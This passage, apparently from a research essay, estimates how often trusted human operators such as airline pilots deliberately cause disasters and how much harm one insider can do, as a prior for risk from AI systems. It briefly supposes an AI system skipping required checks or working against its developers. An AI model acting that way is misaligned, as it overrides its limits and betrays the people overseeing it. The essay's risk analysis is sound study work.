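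IATA is more willing than Boeing to count a crash whose cause is unknown. IATA's *Fewest jet hull losses but rise in total fatalities* (2015) lists 12 fatal accidents and 641 deaths for 2014, including MH370 but not Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine. Its total of 158 deaths for 2022 probably includes the 132 on China Eastern flight 5735. IATA's figures may well include some deliberate operator acts, then, but only unproven ones. If China publishes a report concluding that a pilot crashed flight 5735 on purpose, IATA would have to remove those deaths under its rule.

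Other organisations had essentially the same facts about MH370 but made different choices about whether to count it. FlightGlobal (2014), an aviation news publisher, left it out of a half-year review because the official view at the time was that someone on board had probably acted deliberately. It commented that the safety figures were good with the flight and exceptional without it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2015) counted the flight as one of four major accidents to commercial jets in 2014.

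ICAO's definition is broader than any of these rules, although a quick reading suggests the opposite. Under it, an event during the operation of an aircraft is an accident if any one of three conditions holds:

1. It kills or seriously injures someone, except where the injuries are natural, self-inflicted or inflicted by other people.
2. It damages the aircraft seriously enough to need major repair.
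3. The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

The exception for injuries that people inflict appears only in condition 1. An aircraft flown into the ground meets condition 2 whatever the pilot intended, and one that disappears meets condition 3. Germanwings, China Eastern and MH370 are therefore all accidents under ICAO's definition. Boeing reprints that definition and calls its own rule "generally consistent" with it, but lists the exclusion of hostile action as one of the differences. ICAO counted 474 deaths on scheduled flights in 2015, a total that almost certainly includes those from Germanwings and Metrojet.

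The NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2015* includes illegal acts such as suicide, sabotage, terrorism and aircraft theft in its accident counts but excludes them from its accident rates. A forecaster who wants a base rate that includes deliberate acts would therefore have to calculate it from the counts.

### Rule-breaking stays in

Accident statistics do include violations, where someone deliberately breaks a rule but nobody wants the harm. IATA defines a flight-crew error as a departure from what the organisation expects or from what the crew intends. When a crew fails to follow standard procedures, IATA's analysts record whether the failure was intentional, unintentional or of unknown type. All three count as crew errors and stay in the accident statistics. The category for poor handling also includes pilots who choose to fly below the correct approach path.

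In November 2016, a charter flight operated by the Bolivian airline LaMia ran out of fuel near Medellín, killing 71 of the 77 people aboard, including most of a Brazilian football team. Colombian investigators found that the flight had taken off without the required fuel reserve, and that the crew knew they were short of fuel but did not stop to refuel. The captain put completing the trip ahead of a safety rule. Boeing's 2017 edition lists the crash without distinguishing it from other accidents.

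It is harder to establish how much of the record consists of such cases. In Boeing's 2005 edition, investigators had found a primary cause for 133 of the 177 hull losses between 1995 and 2004, and in 75 of those 133, or 56%, it was the flight crew. Operators' conduct is therefore well represented in the accident rate, but the figure combines violations with slips, lapses and mistakes, so it is little help in estimating how often operators knew they were breaking a rule.

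Whether a crash counts as an accident can depend entirely on the pilot's state of mind. IATA's list of crew errors includes incorrect fuel-switch settings. The Air India crash that killed 260 people will therefore count as a handling error if investigators decide that a pilot moved the two fuel switches by mistake, but it will fall outside IATA's accident statistics if they decide he meant to bring the aircraft down. Mental illness creates a similar problem. IATA has a category for crew members who can't perform their duties because of physical or psychological impairment. That category would include a pilot whose psychosis leaves him unable to fly, but a pilot whose psychosis leads him to crash on purpose would presumably come under deliberate violence.

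### Sabotage in nuclear risk assessment

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for counting them to give a good estimate of the risk, so engineers calculate it. The method, called probabilistic risk assessment, begins with failures that have happened often enough to measure, such as a pump not starting or an operator missing an alarm. Engineers then work out which combinations of failures would melt the core, and multiply and add their probabilities. The first full study of this kind, the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

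That figure leaves out sabotage. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and his study team saw no way to estimate its likelihood. They argued that its consequences should be no worse than those of the worst accidents they had modelled, because a saboteur would release the same radioactive material from the same core.

Even if we accept this argument, it limits the worst case but does little to constrain the average one. In most of the core melts the study modelled, few or no people died soon afterwards, because the containment building held back much of the material or the wind blew it away from towns. A saboteur who understood the plant could try to disable the containment and wait until the wind blew towards a town. The worst possible outcome would be the same, but he would be more likely to cause it.

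Leaving out deliberate acts can also make the estimated frequency of accidents too low. As a simplified example, suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a technician has disabled both on purpose. The true chance of losing both is then about 11 in a million, or eleven times the calculated figure. Adding a third pump would make the calculated chance a thousand times smaller, but it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from a technician who could disable that pump too.

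The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the same omission openly when it adopted safety goals in 1986. One goal is that people living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The Commission said the goals did not cover sabotage or the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It deals with them through separate security rules, which require plants to be able to defend against a specified kind of attack, including one with help from an insider. These rules describe what the attackers can do but don't assign a probability to an attack.

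Reactor risk assessments account for rule violations less fully than aviation statistics do. They include human error, but they usually assume that the crew is trying to run the plant safely and follow procedures. A count of actual reactor accidents includes Chernobyl, however much of the crew's conduct broke the rules. So a forecaster who uses a calculated core-melt frequency as a prior captures less of the effect of operators' aims than one who counts past meltdowns.

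### Chemical accident databases

European records of chemical accidents include deliberate acts. The European Commission runs eMARS, a database of major accidents at sites that handle large amounts of dangerous substances. EU law defines a major accident at these sites as an uncontrolled event, such as a large release, fire or explosion, that leads to serious danger, and the definition doesn't mention intent. The eMARS reporting form has separate codes for operator error, wilful disobedience and malicious intervention, which correspond fairly well to error, violation and intended harm. ARIA, the French environment ministry's much larger database of industrial accidents, also records malicious acts.

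These databases come closest to satisfying the first premise as it stands, but they are hard to turn into a base rate. They list events but not the number of plants or years of operation, so a forecaster has to find those figures elsewhere. They also depend on what sites and national authorities report, and the police may not share the details of a criminal case. The label "malicious" also covers arson and theft by outsiders, so someone would have to read the individual reports to find the deliberate acts by operators.

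### Why safety and security have separate statistics

Separating deliberate acts from accidents makes sense for the people who produce the figures, because they want to know which hazards to work on and whether their work is succeeding. Longer runways and better landing training prevent overruns, and a falling overrun rate is a sign that they are working. Neither would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot. If one suicidal pilot doubled an airline's accident rate, its safety staff could waste years looking for a fault in their procedures.

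It is also hard to estimate a stable rate for deliberate acts, because hijackers and bombers change their methods when security improves, whereas metal fatigue does not adapt to inspections. Police and intelligence services, rather than accident investigators, deal with these acts, and much of what they learn is secret.

Commercial interest might partly explain why accident statistics exclude deliberate acts, since aircraft makers and airlines benefit from lower numbers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the NTSB doesn't sell aircraft and still excludes illegal acts from its rates, and Boeing and IATA publish their exclusions.

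Statistics designed for managing safety are a poor basis for estimating the risk from agents with aims of their own, because the people who compiled them removed intended harm, which they considered a different problem. Security statistics don't fill the gap. They group events by hostile intent, so deliberate acts by trusted operators, such as pilots, are a small minority among attacks by hijackers, bombers and missile crews.

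### Effect on an accident prior

| Source | Intended harm by operators | Violations | Effect on a prior for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Out, along with undetermined cases | In | Too low for deliberate harm |
| IATA | Out if established, sometimes in if unresolved | In, as crew error | Too low, though perhaps by less |
| ICAO definition | In if the aircraft is badly damaged or missing | In | Covers deliberate harm, mixed with attacks by outsiders |
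| NTSB | In the counts, out of the rates | In | Too low if taken from the rates |
| *Reactor Safety Study* and 1986 safety goals | Out | Largely missing | Too low by an unknown amount |
| eMARS and ARIA | In if reported | In if reported | Covers both, but gives no rate without data on exposure |

Accident records therefore usually include failures caused by deliberate rule-breaking, but often leave out those caused by intent to harm. An AI system that skips a required check to finish its task resembles the LaMia captain, and aviation's accident rates include crashes like his. The best-known rates exclude, by design, crashes like the one caused by the Germanwings co-pilot, who is the closer comparison for an AI system that works against its developers.

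Someone defending the accident prior could switch to ICAO's totals, which include both men. That would be a fair answer on frequency, provided the forecaster then separated operators from outsiders. But a single rate for accidents and deliberate acts can hide a difference in their trends. Better engineering has made accidental crashes much rarer, and there is no reason to assume that it has reduced deliberate ones at the same pace. Using separate terms for accidents and deliberate harm would let a forecaster adjust each on its own evidence. The published rates from Boeing and IATA are a reasonable source for the accident term, but they don't provide a figure for deliberate harm.

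## How often operators cause disasters on purpose

Any estimate of how often operators deliberately cause harm has to come from the crashes that the published rates leave out. It will be rough, because there are few such crashes and most lack an official finding.

### Adding the missing crashes back

Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, with 1,115 deaths on board. Its figures omit China Eastern 5735, which killed 132 people, and Air India 171, which killed 241 on board. With those two crashes added, the share of deliberate acts depends on whether either crash was deliberate.

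| Assumption | Deliberate share of fatal events | Deliberate share of deaths on board |
|---|---|---|
| Both crashes were deliberate | 2 of 33 (6%) | 373 of 1,488 (25%) |
| China Eastern was deliberate, Air India was an accident | 1 of 33 (3%) | 132 of 1,488 (9%) |
| China Eastern was deliberate, Air India stays out of the count | 1 of 32 (3%) | 132 of 1,247 (11%) |

Deliberate crashes account for a much larger share of deaths than of events because they usually kill nearly everyone aboard. Boeing's 31 accidents killed an average of 36 people on board, and six of those accidents did no substantial damage to the aircraft.

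Neither crash has been officially ruled intentional, but the evidence of intent is stronger for China Eastern. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, said in a New York Times article that the signs of a struggle were not conclusive, but he agreed that the fuel was cut off from the cockpit.

It is not settled whether the crash of Air India 171 was deliberate. In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera reported that investigators had concluded that the captain "almost certainly" cut off the fuel on purpose. The newspaper cited sources in Western aviation agencies, and the Indian authorities had not responded (Khaleej Times, *Air India flight 171 crash*, 2026). *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the Indian investigators have carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from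 records and interviews. The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. If the investigators find that a pilot made a slip, the deliberate share of deaths falls from 25% to 9%.

Adding both crashes raises the number of fatal events by 6% and the number of deaths by a third. A forecaster who used Boeing's rate to estimate the chance of a fatal crash would therefore have underestimated it only slightly.

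### Why the deliberate share has grown

A 2022 Bloomberg analysis, republished by Insurance Journal, counted 554 deaths in four proven or suspected murder-suicides by airline pilots since 2013: LAM Mozambique 470, MH370, Germanwings 9525 and China Eastern 5735. Pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes killed 1,745 people on Western-built jets from 2012 to 2021. The China Eastern crash happened in 2022, outside that period. Without it, deliberate acts account for 422 of 2,167 deaths, or 19%.

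Petersen (2025) gives a higher share in *800 Lives Lost*, attributing 32% of deaths since 2014 (about 800 of some 2,500) to pilot suicide. She counts the Air India crash as deliberate, uses an early death toll of 279 instead of 260, and omits some large crashes with other causes, including LaMia in 2016 and the bombing of Metrojet 9268. Correcting the Air India toll and adding those two crashes lowers the share to 28%, and adding the others she omitted would lower it further.

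Bloomberg also mentions four earlier intentional crashes that killed 389 people. These are evidently Japan Air Lines 350 in 1982, Royal Air Maroc 630 in 1994, SilkAir 185 in 1997 and EgyptAir 990 in 1999, whose death tolls add up to 389. Investigators disagreed about whether the last two were intentional. The Royal Air Maroc aircraft was a propeller plane, and the other three were jets of the kind Boeing covers.

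These cases let us compare deliberate crashes with accidents over the whole jet age. Boeing gives 998 million departures since 1959 but no total for the last twenty years. Dividing its regional accident counts by its regional accident rates gives about 285 million departures for 2016 to 2025. Boeing says departures rose 22% from the previous decade, which implies about 234 million for 2006 to 2015 and about 520 million for the two decades together. It also says fatal accidents roughly halved between the two decades, so there were about 62 in the earlier one.

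| Period | Departures | Fatal accidents in Boeing's count | Proven or suspected deliberate crashes | Accidents per billion departures | Deliberate crashes per billion departures | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | 478 million | about 550 | 3 | about 1,150 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2006–2025 | 520 million | about 93 | 5 | about 180 | 10 | 5% |

The five later crashes are Bloomberg's four and Air India 171. The accident rate fell by more than 80% between the two periods, but the rate of deliberate crashes may not have changed, since the difference between three crashes and five could easily be chance. Bloomberg describes deaths from pilot suicide as rising, but with so few events the rise might only reflect which aircraft were involved. The 0.5% for the earlier period is probably too low, because early flight recorders stored few measurements, so investigators had less chance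 of recognising a deliberate act.

The arithmetic behind the rising share is simple. If *u* is the rate of unintended disasters and *d* the rate of deliberate ones, the deliberate share is

*d* / (*u* + *d*).

Suppose 96 of every 100 disasters are unintended and 4 are deliberate. Boeing's fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades. The same fall in unintended disasters would leave about 38 of them, so the deliberate share would rise from 4% to over 9% even if the number of deliberate disasters stayed at 4.

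Most measures that reduced *u* do nothing about *d*. An alarm that warns of high ground helps a crew that doesn't know where it is, but a pilot who intends to crash will ignore it. Simulator training makes pilots better at flying, whatever they intend to do. Stronger cockpit doors, which airlines fitted to stop hijackers, helped the LAM and Germanwings pilots lock out their colleagues.

Measures aimed at deliberate acts have been weaker. After Germanwings, European regulators recommended always having two people in the cockpit, but China Eastern 5735 had three pilots when it crashed. Regulators also made it easier for pilots to get psychological treatment without losing their licences. This may have prevented some crashes, but there is no way to count them. In 2015, an expert panel advising the FAA found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such cases.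 Automatic limits on what a pilot can do might work better, but the former accident investigator Benjamin Berman told Bloomberg that the pilot should remain in ultimate charge of the aircraft.

### Suicides in light aircraft

American studies of pilot suicide cover more cases, nearly all in general aviation (private flying, flight training and most other flying outside the airlines and the military). Researchers typically count the fatal crashes in the NTSB's database that its investigators attributed to suicide, then divide by all fatal crashes in the same years. Russell Lewis and colleagues at the FAA's medical research institute (2014) found 8 suicides among 2,758 fatal accidents from 2003 to 2012, or 0.29%. A systematic review of depression and suicide in airline pilots, *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, reports 24 of 7,244 from 1993 to 2012, or 0.33%.

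A later study, *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, compared the five years before that crash with the two years after it. It found 6 suicides among 1,292 fatal accidents before the crash (0.46%) and 3 among 454 after it (0.66%). The counts are so small that the difference is weak evidence of an increase.

These shares are about a tenth of the 5% for airline jets since 2006, but deliberate crashes per flight hour are some eight to ten times more common in light aircraft. Americans fly a little over 20 million hours a year in general aviation, so eight suicides in a decade is roughly one per 25 to 30 million hours. Five deliberate airline crashes in about 1.2 billion flight hours is one per 240 million. The deliberate share is lower in light aircraft only because they crash by accident so often, so a forecaster who compared the shares alone would rank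 the two groups in the wrong order.

The light-aircraft cases are also a different kind of event, because most of these pilots killed only themselves. Only one passenger died in the nine suicides that *Copycats* describes. These cases are evidence about suicide in an aircraft, but they are weak evidence of how often a trusted operator will kill the people in his care.

### A rate per departure

With so few airline cases, dividing events by departures gives a figure that one more crash could change a great deal. A statistical model can show how wide the uncertainty is. The Poisson model is the usual choice for rare events that happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the rate per departure is λ and there are *n* departures, the probability of exactly *k* events is

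(λ*n*)^*k* × e^(−λ*n*) / *k*!

If the true rate were 10 per billion departures, we would expect about five events in 520 million departures, but the formula gives an 11% chance of two or fewer. A count of two is therefore compatible with a true rate more than twice the observed rate.

To work back from the count to the rate, we also need a prior for λ. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible rates with two settings, *a* and *b*. They work as if we had already seen *a* events in *b* departures. After *k* events in *n* departures, the updated curve is another gamma distribution, with an average of

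(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*).

The Jeffreys prior, which Freitas-Groff applied to dangerous inventions, sets *a* to one half and *b* to zero in this model. It adds only half an event to the count, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the data.

The low count includes two crashes from 2006 to 2025, Germanwings 9525 and LAM 470. The LAM flight crashed in Namibia in November 2013, killing all 33 people aboard. Namibian investigators attributed the crash to autopilot settings made by a person they believed to be the captain, who was alone in the cockpit. Two events give an estimate of 4.8 deliberate disasters per billion departures, or one in about 208 million. If the model and prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 0.8 and 12 per billion. If the Namibian finding doesn't establish intent, only Germanwings counts, and the estimate falls to 2.9 per billion,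 with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 9.

The high count adds MH370, China Eastern 5735 and Air India 171, for five in total. The estimate becomes 11 per billion, or one in about 95 million, with an interval of 3.7 to 21. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so having so few events creates at least as much uncertainty as the disagreement over which ones to include.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat crashes as independent when publicity about one may prompt another. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period*, for instance, found that the risk of pilot suicide in American light aircraft more than tripled in the year after 11 September 2001.

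### A rate per pilot-year

Departures are a poor unit for measuring how often deliberate acts happen, although they are a natural one for accidents. Boeing's *2005 Statistical Summary* (2006) uses departures because accidents correlate more strongly with them than with other measures of exposure. A normal flight is most dangerous near the runway. In Boeing's latest figures, landing takes up 1% of flight time but accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, while cruise accounts for 10%. But four of the five crashes since 2006 that are known or suspected to be deliberate began in or near cruise, and the fifth, Air India's, happened just after take-off.

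The risk of a deliberate crash depends on how many pilots come to want one. Doubling the number of flights each pilot makes would probably not double the number who become suicidal, so a rate per pilot-year (one pilot employed for one year) measures this risk better than a rate per flight.

Boeing counted 30,660 jets in 2025, including some that were temporarily parked. It doesn't count pilots, but assuming ten per jet, there were about 307,000. As a rough check, Boeing's total of 78.3 million flight hours, with two pilots on each flight, works out to about 510 hours per pilot. That is plausible given legal limits of 900 to 1,000 hours a year in Europe and the United States. If the number of pilots was proportional to departures, 520 million departures correspond to about 4.8 million pilot-years.

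| Count, 2006–2025 | Events | Rate per billion departures (95% interval) | Rate per million pilot-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official findings only | 2 | 4.8 (0.8–12) | 0.5 (0.09–1.3) |
| With suspected cases | 5 | 11 (3.7–21) | 1.1 (0.4–2.3) |

The number of pilots per jet is an assumption and could reasonably be anywhere from 8 to 14. This uncertainty affects the estimate less than the small number of crashes does. Across that staffing range, the lowest result from the low count is about 0.05 per million pilot-years, and the highest from the high count is about 3.

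To get a single figure, we can count the two established cases and China Eastern in full, and give MH370 and Air India even odds of having been deliberate. That makes four expected events, or 0.9 per million pilot-years. The later calculations for AI round this to one deliberate disaster per million pilot-years, with a range of 0.05 to 3.

At that rate, 307,000 pilots would cause a disaster on purpose about once every three years. This rarity is one reason screening is so hard. In a survey of airline pilots cited in *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, 4.1% had thought in the previous two weeks that they would be better off dead, or had thought of harming themselves. If that share holds for all 307,000, over 12,000 pilots have such thoughts at any given time. Even if every pilot who crashes an airliner on purpose is among them, only about one in 40,000 of them would do so in a given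 year. A test based on these thoughts would ground thousands of harmless people and discourage the rest from answering honestly.

### Unrecognised cases and failed attempts

Investigators probably miss some deliberate crashes. Ynetnews' *From MH370 to Germanwings* (2026) notes that investigators and airlines have often been reluctant to conclude that a pilot killed his passengers on purpose, particularly without a proven motive. The American studies suggest that recognising a deliberate crash depends heavily on what the pilot did beforehand. Of the nine pilots in *Copycats*, six had told someone they intended to kill themselves and two had left notes. If a pilot told nobody and flew into a hill, the same database might well list the crash as an accident. According to Bloomberg, airline pilots who crashed on purpose mostly gave no such clues to colleagues, friends or family.

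The high count could also include crashes that were not deliberate. It would drop to three if MH370 and Air India 171 were both unintended. Neither overcounting nor undercounting is likely to move the estimated rate outside the range of 0.05 to 3 per million pilot-years. If all three suspected crashes were unintended, the estimate would still be about 0.5. It would exceed 3 only if researchers found about nine deliberate crashes beyond the five in the high count.

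Failed attempts are a bigger gap in the accident records. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of a Horizon Air jet reached for the handles that shut off fuel to the engines, and the crew stopped him. He later said he had thought he was dreaming. On 30 September 2026 the co-pilot of flydubai flight 1073, which was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 passengers and crew, reportedly tried to crash the aircraft. Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026) reports that it landed safely in Saudi Arabia. A colleague had stabbed the other pilot.

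The flydubai flight falls outside the twenty-year period, and it would not have changed the count anyway, because the rate covers only completed disasters. Pilots must try to cause disasters more often than they succeed, but nobody keeps a reliable worldwide list of attempts that colleagues stopped or that pilots abandoned, so we don't know how much more often.

### Do other industries have similar rates?

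Airline flying is unusually easy to study because aircraft carry recorders, most crashes are investigated, and Boeing publishes figures on how much airlines fly. It may also be unusually vulnerable to deliberate crashes, because a pilot who wants to die can destroy the aircraft within minutes. A suicidal operator at a chemical plant has no similar reason to use the plant. On the other hand, airline pilots must pass regular medical examinations that workers in many other industries never face, which reduces the risk. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

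The nuclear record is too small to show whether reactor operators are as likely as pilots to cause a disaster deliberately, or far less likely. No operator is known to have deliberately melted a core. Suppose the world's 440 or so power reactors each have 45 control-room operators, or about 20,000 people in all. At the pilots' rate of one deliberate disaster per million person-years, we would expect one in 50 years, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

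## How much harm one human insider can do

An estimate of AI risk needs to cover severity as well as frequency. The five airline crashes since 2006 that are known or suspected to be deliberate killed between 33 and 260 people each, and 163 on average. Steinhardt's threshold for a catastrophe, about eight million deaths, is some 30,000 times the highest of these tolls. Someone defending the accident prior could argue that the harm therefore stays far below catastrophe even when operators cause it deliberately. That is reassuring about AI only if whatever limited the harm in these crashes would also limit the harm from an AI system.

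### Reach and the decision to act

Reach is the distribution of harm given that an agent has decided to act. If *H* is the number of deaths and *D* is the decision, reach consists of the probabilities P(*H* > *h* | *D*) for every possible toll *h*. The expected harm from one person in a year is then

P(*D*) × E(*H* | *D*),

or the probability of deciding multiplied by the average harm that follows. A night watchman with a grudge and a contented missile officer could have the same expected harm for opposite reasons.

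The estimate of one deliberate disaster per million pilot-years mixes the two factors, because it counts only completed disasters. Suppose colleagues stop half of all attempts. Two pilots in a million would then decide to crash an airliner in a given year, and the average harm per decision would be about 82 deaths, since half the attempts would kill nobody. The expected harm is 163 deaths per million pilot-years either way, but the split matters for AI because an AI system might decide to act more or less often than a pilot, succeed more or less often, and do more or less harm when it succeeds. If we applied a single multiplier to the pilots' rate, readers couldn't tell which of these differed.

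An insider's decision to do harm and the reach of his post can also affect each other. *Key aircraft incidents that reshaped aviation safety rules since 9/11* (Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that, according to Israeli officials, the co-pilot who attacked his captain on flydubai flight 1073 had planned the attack before he joined the airline. If so, he may have wanted the job for its reach. Posts that attract such people could have a higher rate of deliberate acts than others, although employers also tend to vet people more carefully for those posts.

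### What limits one person

The number of people each pilot killed depended mostly on how many were on board. Four of the five crashes killed everyone on the aircraft, and the Air India crash killed all but one, as well as 19 people on the ground. In August 2018 a ground worker took an empty Horizon Air plane from Seattle's airport and crashed it on an island, killing only himself. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and meant to die, according to Bloomberg's *Horizon Air Worker Who Stole and Crashed Plane on Island* (2018). Planes of that type carry about 76 passengers. If he had crashed a full one with the same intent, he would have killed more people than died in the LAM crash in Namibia.

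A pilot can kill more people than the aircraft carries by crashing it into an occupied building. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, fewer than 250 of whom were passengers or crew on the four aircraft. The hijackers were outsiders working in teams, so the attacks do not belong in a count of deliberate operator events, but they show how much harm an airliner can do when the person flying it picks a crowded target.

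A person can also be in only one place at a time. His whole town trusted the English family doctor Harold Shipman, and a public inquiry identified 215 patients he had killed. This took him more than twenty years because he killed them one at a time, mostly in their own homes. A pilot who crashes an airliner can kill that many people within minutes, but he usually dies too, so he cannot do it again.

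Skill and time also limit the harm one insider can do. Someone who knows a Boeing 737 thoroughly may know nothing about reactors or bank transfers, and learning a second trade well enough to misuse it takes years. He also has to sleep, go to work and appear normal there.

A person generally needs other people's help to do much more harm than this. The wars and forced labour in Steinhardt's table killed millions, and individual leaders started some of those wars, but leaders needed soldiers to fight, officials to requisition food and clerks to keep the lists. Any of these people could refuse, stall or warn someone, and a leader who loses enough of them loses most of his power to do harm. This dependence on others didn't prevent the 39 catastrophes in those two categories, so it slows harm down but doesn't rule it out.

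Colleagues can also step in directly, but they are less reliable than employers tend to think. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Managers often believe that insider threats exist only in other organisations, and they trust background checks too much. Staff see warning signs and explain them away, or assume that somebody else will report them. Insiders know the security measures, including the ones their colleagues skip. Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders always work alone. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in 1984, so a rule that guards must work in pairs would not have saved her.

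### flydubai 1073

Several of these limits took effect within about a minute on the flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026. According to investigators in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) reported three days later that the wounded captain managed to open the cockpit door and that passengers and crew overpowered the attacker. The aircraft had fallen about 16,000 feet by the time they did.

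The Straits Times' *Omani flydubai co-pilot planned 911-style suicide attack on Israel flight, says UAE* (2026) summarises the fuller account that the UAE's attorney-general gave on 9 October. The co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, had intended to fly the aircraft into a passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. Prosecutors think the attacks of 11 September inspired him. He had used two earlier flights to Tel Aviv to learn the route, and told investigators he had taken boxing lessons to prepare. He confessed with his lawyer present and said he had acted alone, but no court had tested any of this when the attorney-general spoke.

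Accounts differ slightly on who opened the cockpit door. According to Pavithran's *flydubai incident* (2026), a pilot who was due to fly the return leg noticed the door opening and closing oddly and used the access code to get in. The Associated Press' *FlyDubai co-pilot intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport* (2026), published the same day, still credited the captain with opening it. Both could be true if the captain got the door open and the co-pilot kept trying to shut it. On the Germanwings flight, everyone who wanted the door open was outside the cockpit.

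Cranky Flier's *The Unsuccessful Downing of flydubai 1073* (2026), a post on an airline blog, argues that a locked cockpit door helps an attacker who is already inside. It says the passengers survived because the captain unlocked the door, two off-duty pilots who could fly the aircraft were on board, and the Boeing 737 MAX did not break up. Tracking data show the plane dropping from about 33,000 feet to 18,000 in forty seconds and nearing 600 knots. The dive damaged the rudder. If the two off-duty pilots had taken a different flight, a badly injured captain or a passenger would have had to land the plane.

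The co-pilot failed partly because of human limits that apply on any flight. He had to wait for the airline to put him on the right route, and he couldn't fight the captain and fly to Tel Aviv at the same time. But he also failed because of who happened to be sitting near the cockpit. One attempt with no deaths is poor evidence that such attempts usually fail.

His choice of target is more informative because, if the prosecutors are right, he wanted to kill more people than were on board. The dive began well short of Tel Aviv, and it isn't clear whether he had given up on attacking the terminal or the controls moved during the struggle. If the plane had crashed there, about 180 people would have died, and investigators might never have learned about the terminal. A forecaster would then have seen another pilot who killed everyone on board, with no sign that he wanted to kill anyone else.

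The case also supports Bunn and Sagan's doubts about vetting. The attorney-general said that the co-pilot had met every professional and security requirement and that no check had revealed extremist views, but Al-Monitor mentions media reports that Oman had already barred him from flying because of such views. Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026) reports that prosecutors list Royal Air Maroc among his former employers, but Royal Air Maroc says it trained him for three months and then rejected his application. Cranky Flier adds that Israel's rules should have kept an Omani pilot off the route, and that Israel relied on airlines to apply them. Flydubai is government-owned, which is a reason for some caution about the official account that its checks were in order.

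Payne and Plucinska (2026) report in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* that airline executives have since acknowledged that it is hard to guard against a rogue pilot. Lampert, Hepher and colleagues (2026) report in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* that Saudi Arabia opened a safety investigation alongside the criminal one, although safety investigations are not mandatory after a deliberate act. Failed attempts can therefore leave no public safety report, which makes it harder to learn what stopped them.

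### Sabotage at Doel 4 and the anthrax letters

Pilots are an unusual kind of insider because hundreds of people are inside the machine they control. In August 2014, someone deliberately wrecked the steam turbine of the Doel 4 nuclear reactor near Antwerp. The reactor shut down automatically, no radiation escaped and nobody was hurt. The plant stayed out of service for more than four months, and outside estimates put the cost above $100 million. Investigators suspected an insider, since few other people could have reached the equipment, but years later they had not publicly named a culprit.

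In a reactor of this type, the steam that drives the turbine never passes through the core. A person with access to the turbine can cost the owner a great deal of money, but the radioactive material is in another part of the plant, behind other barriers. We don't know whether the saboteur picked the turbine because he only wanted to hurt the company or because it was all he could reach. Doel 4 counts as a success for nuclear safeguards only if he wanted to release radioactive material.

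In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take a long course of antibiotics. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters on his own. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

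If the FBI is right about Ivins, the harm depended much less on how many people were near the insider, since he worked in one building and his victims lived in several states. The death toll was well below what a scientist with his access might have caused, and some of the letters told the reader to take an antibiotic. The FBI's theory was that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on, which would explain why he didn't try to kill as many people as possible. In emails the year before, Ivins had described paranoid and delusional thoughts, but he kept his access to the laboratory.

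Of these insiders, the Germanwings co-pilot caused the most deaths, with 150, followed by the sender of the anthrax letters with five and the Doel saboteur with none. Ranking them by how much harm their posts made possible might well put the sender of the letters above the co-pilot. A death toll is only one of the outcomes that a post makes possible, and it also depends on what the person wanted.

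### Why the harm record is truncated

The airline record has a further problem, which more cases of the same kind would not fix. It is truncated, meaning that recorded harm stops at roughly the size of the system, whatever the operator wanted. (Statisticians would call such figures censored, and keep "truncated" for records that leave out the larger cases altogether.)

Suppose that ten operators have each deliberately destroyed a system holding 300 people, and that everyone died each time. The record shows ten events and 3,000 deaths, an average of 300. At least two accounts of these operators fit it perfectly:

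- None of the ten would have killed more than 300 people, whatever they had been running.
- Nine of them would have stopped at 300, but the tenth would have killed everyone the system held, however many that was.

Now put ten people like them in charge of systems that hold 30,000 people each. Under the first account, the average toll is still 300. Under the second it is

(9 × 300 + 1 × 30,000) / 10 = 3,270.

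For systems that hold three million people, the second account gives an average of 300,270. The original record is equally probable under both accounts, so neither it nor a hundred more cases from 300-person systems would give a reason to favour one over the other.

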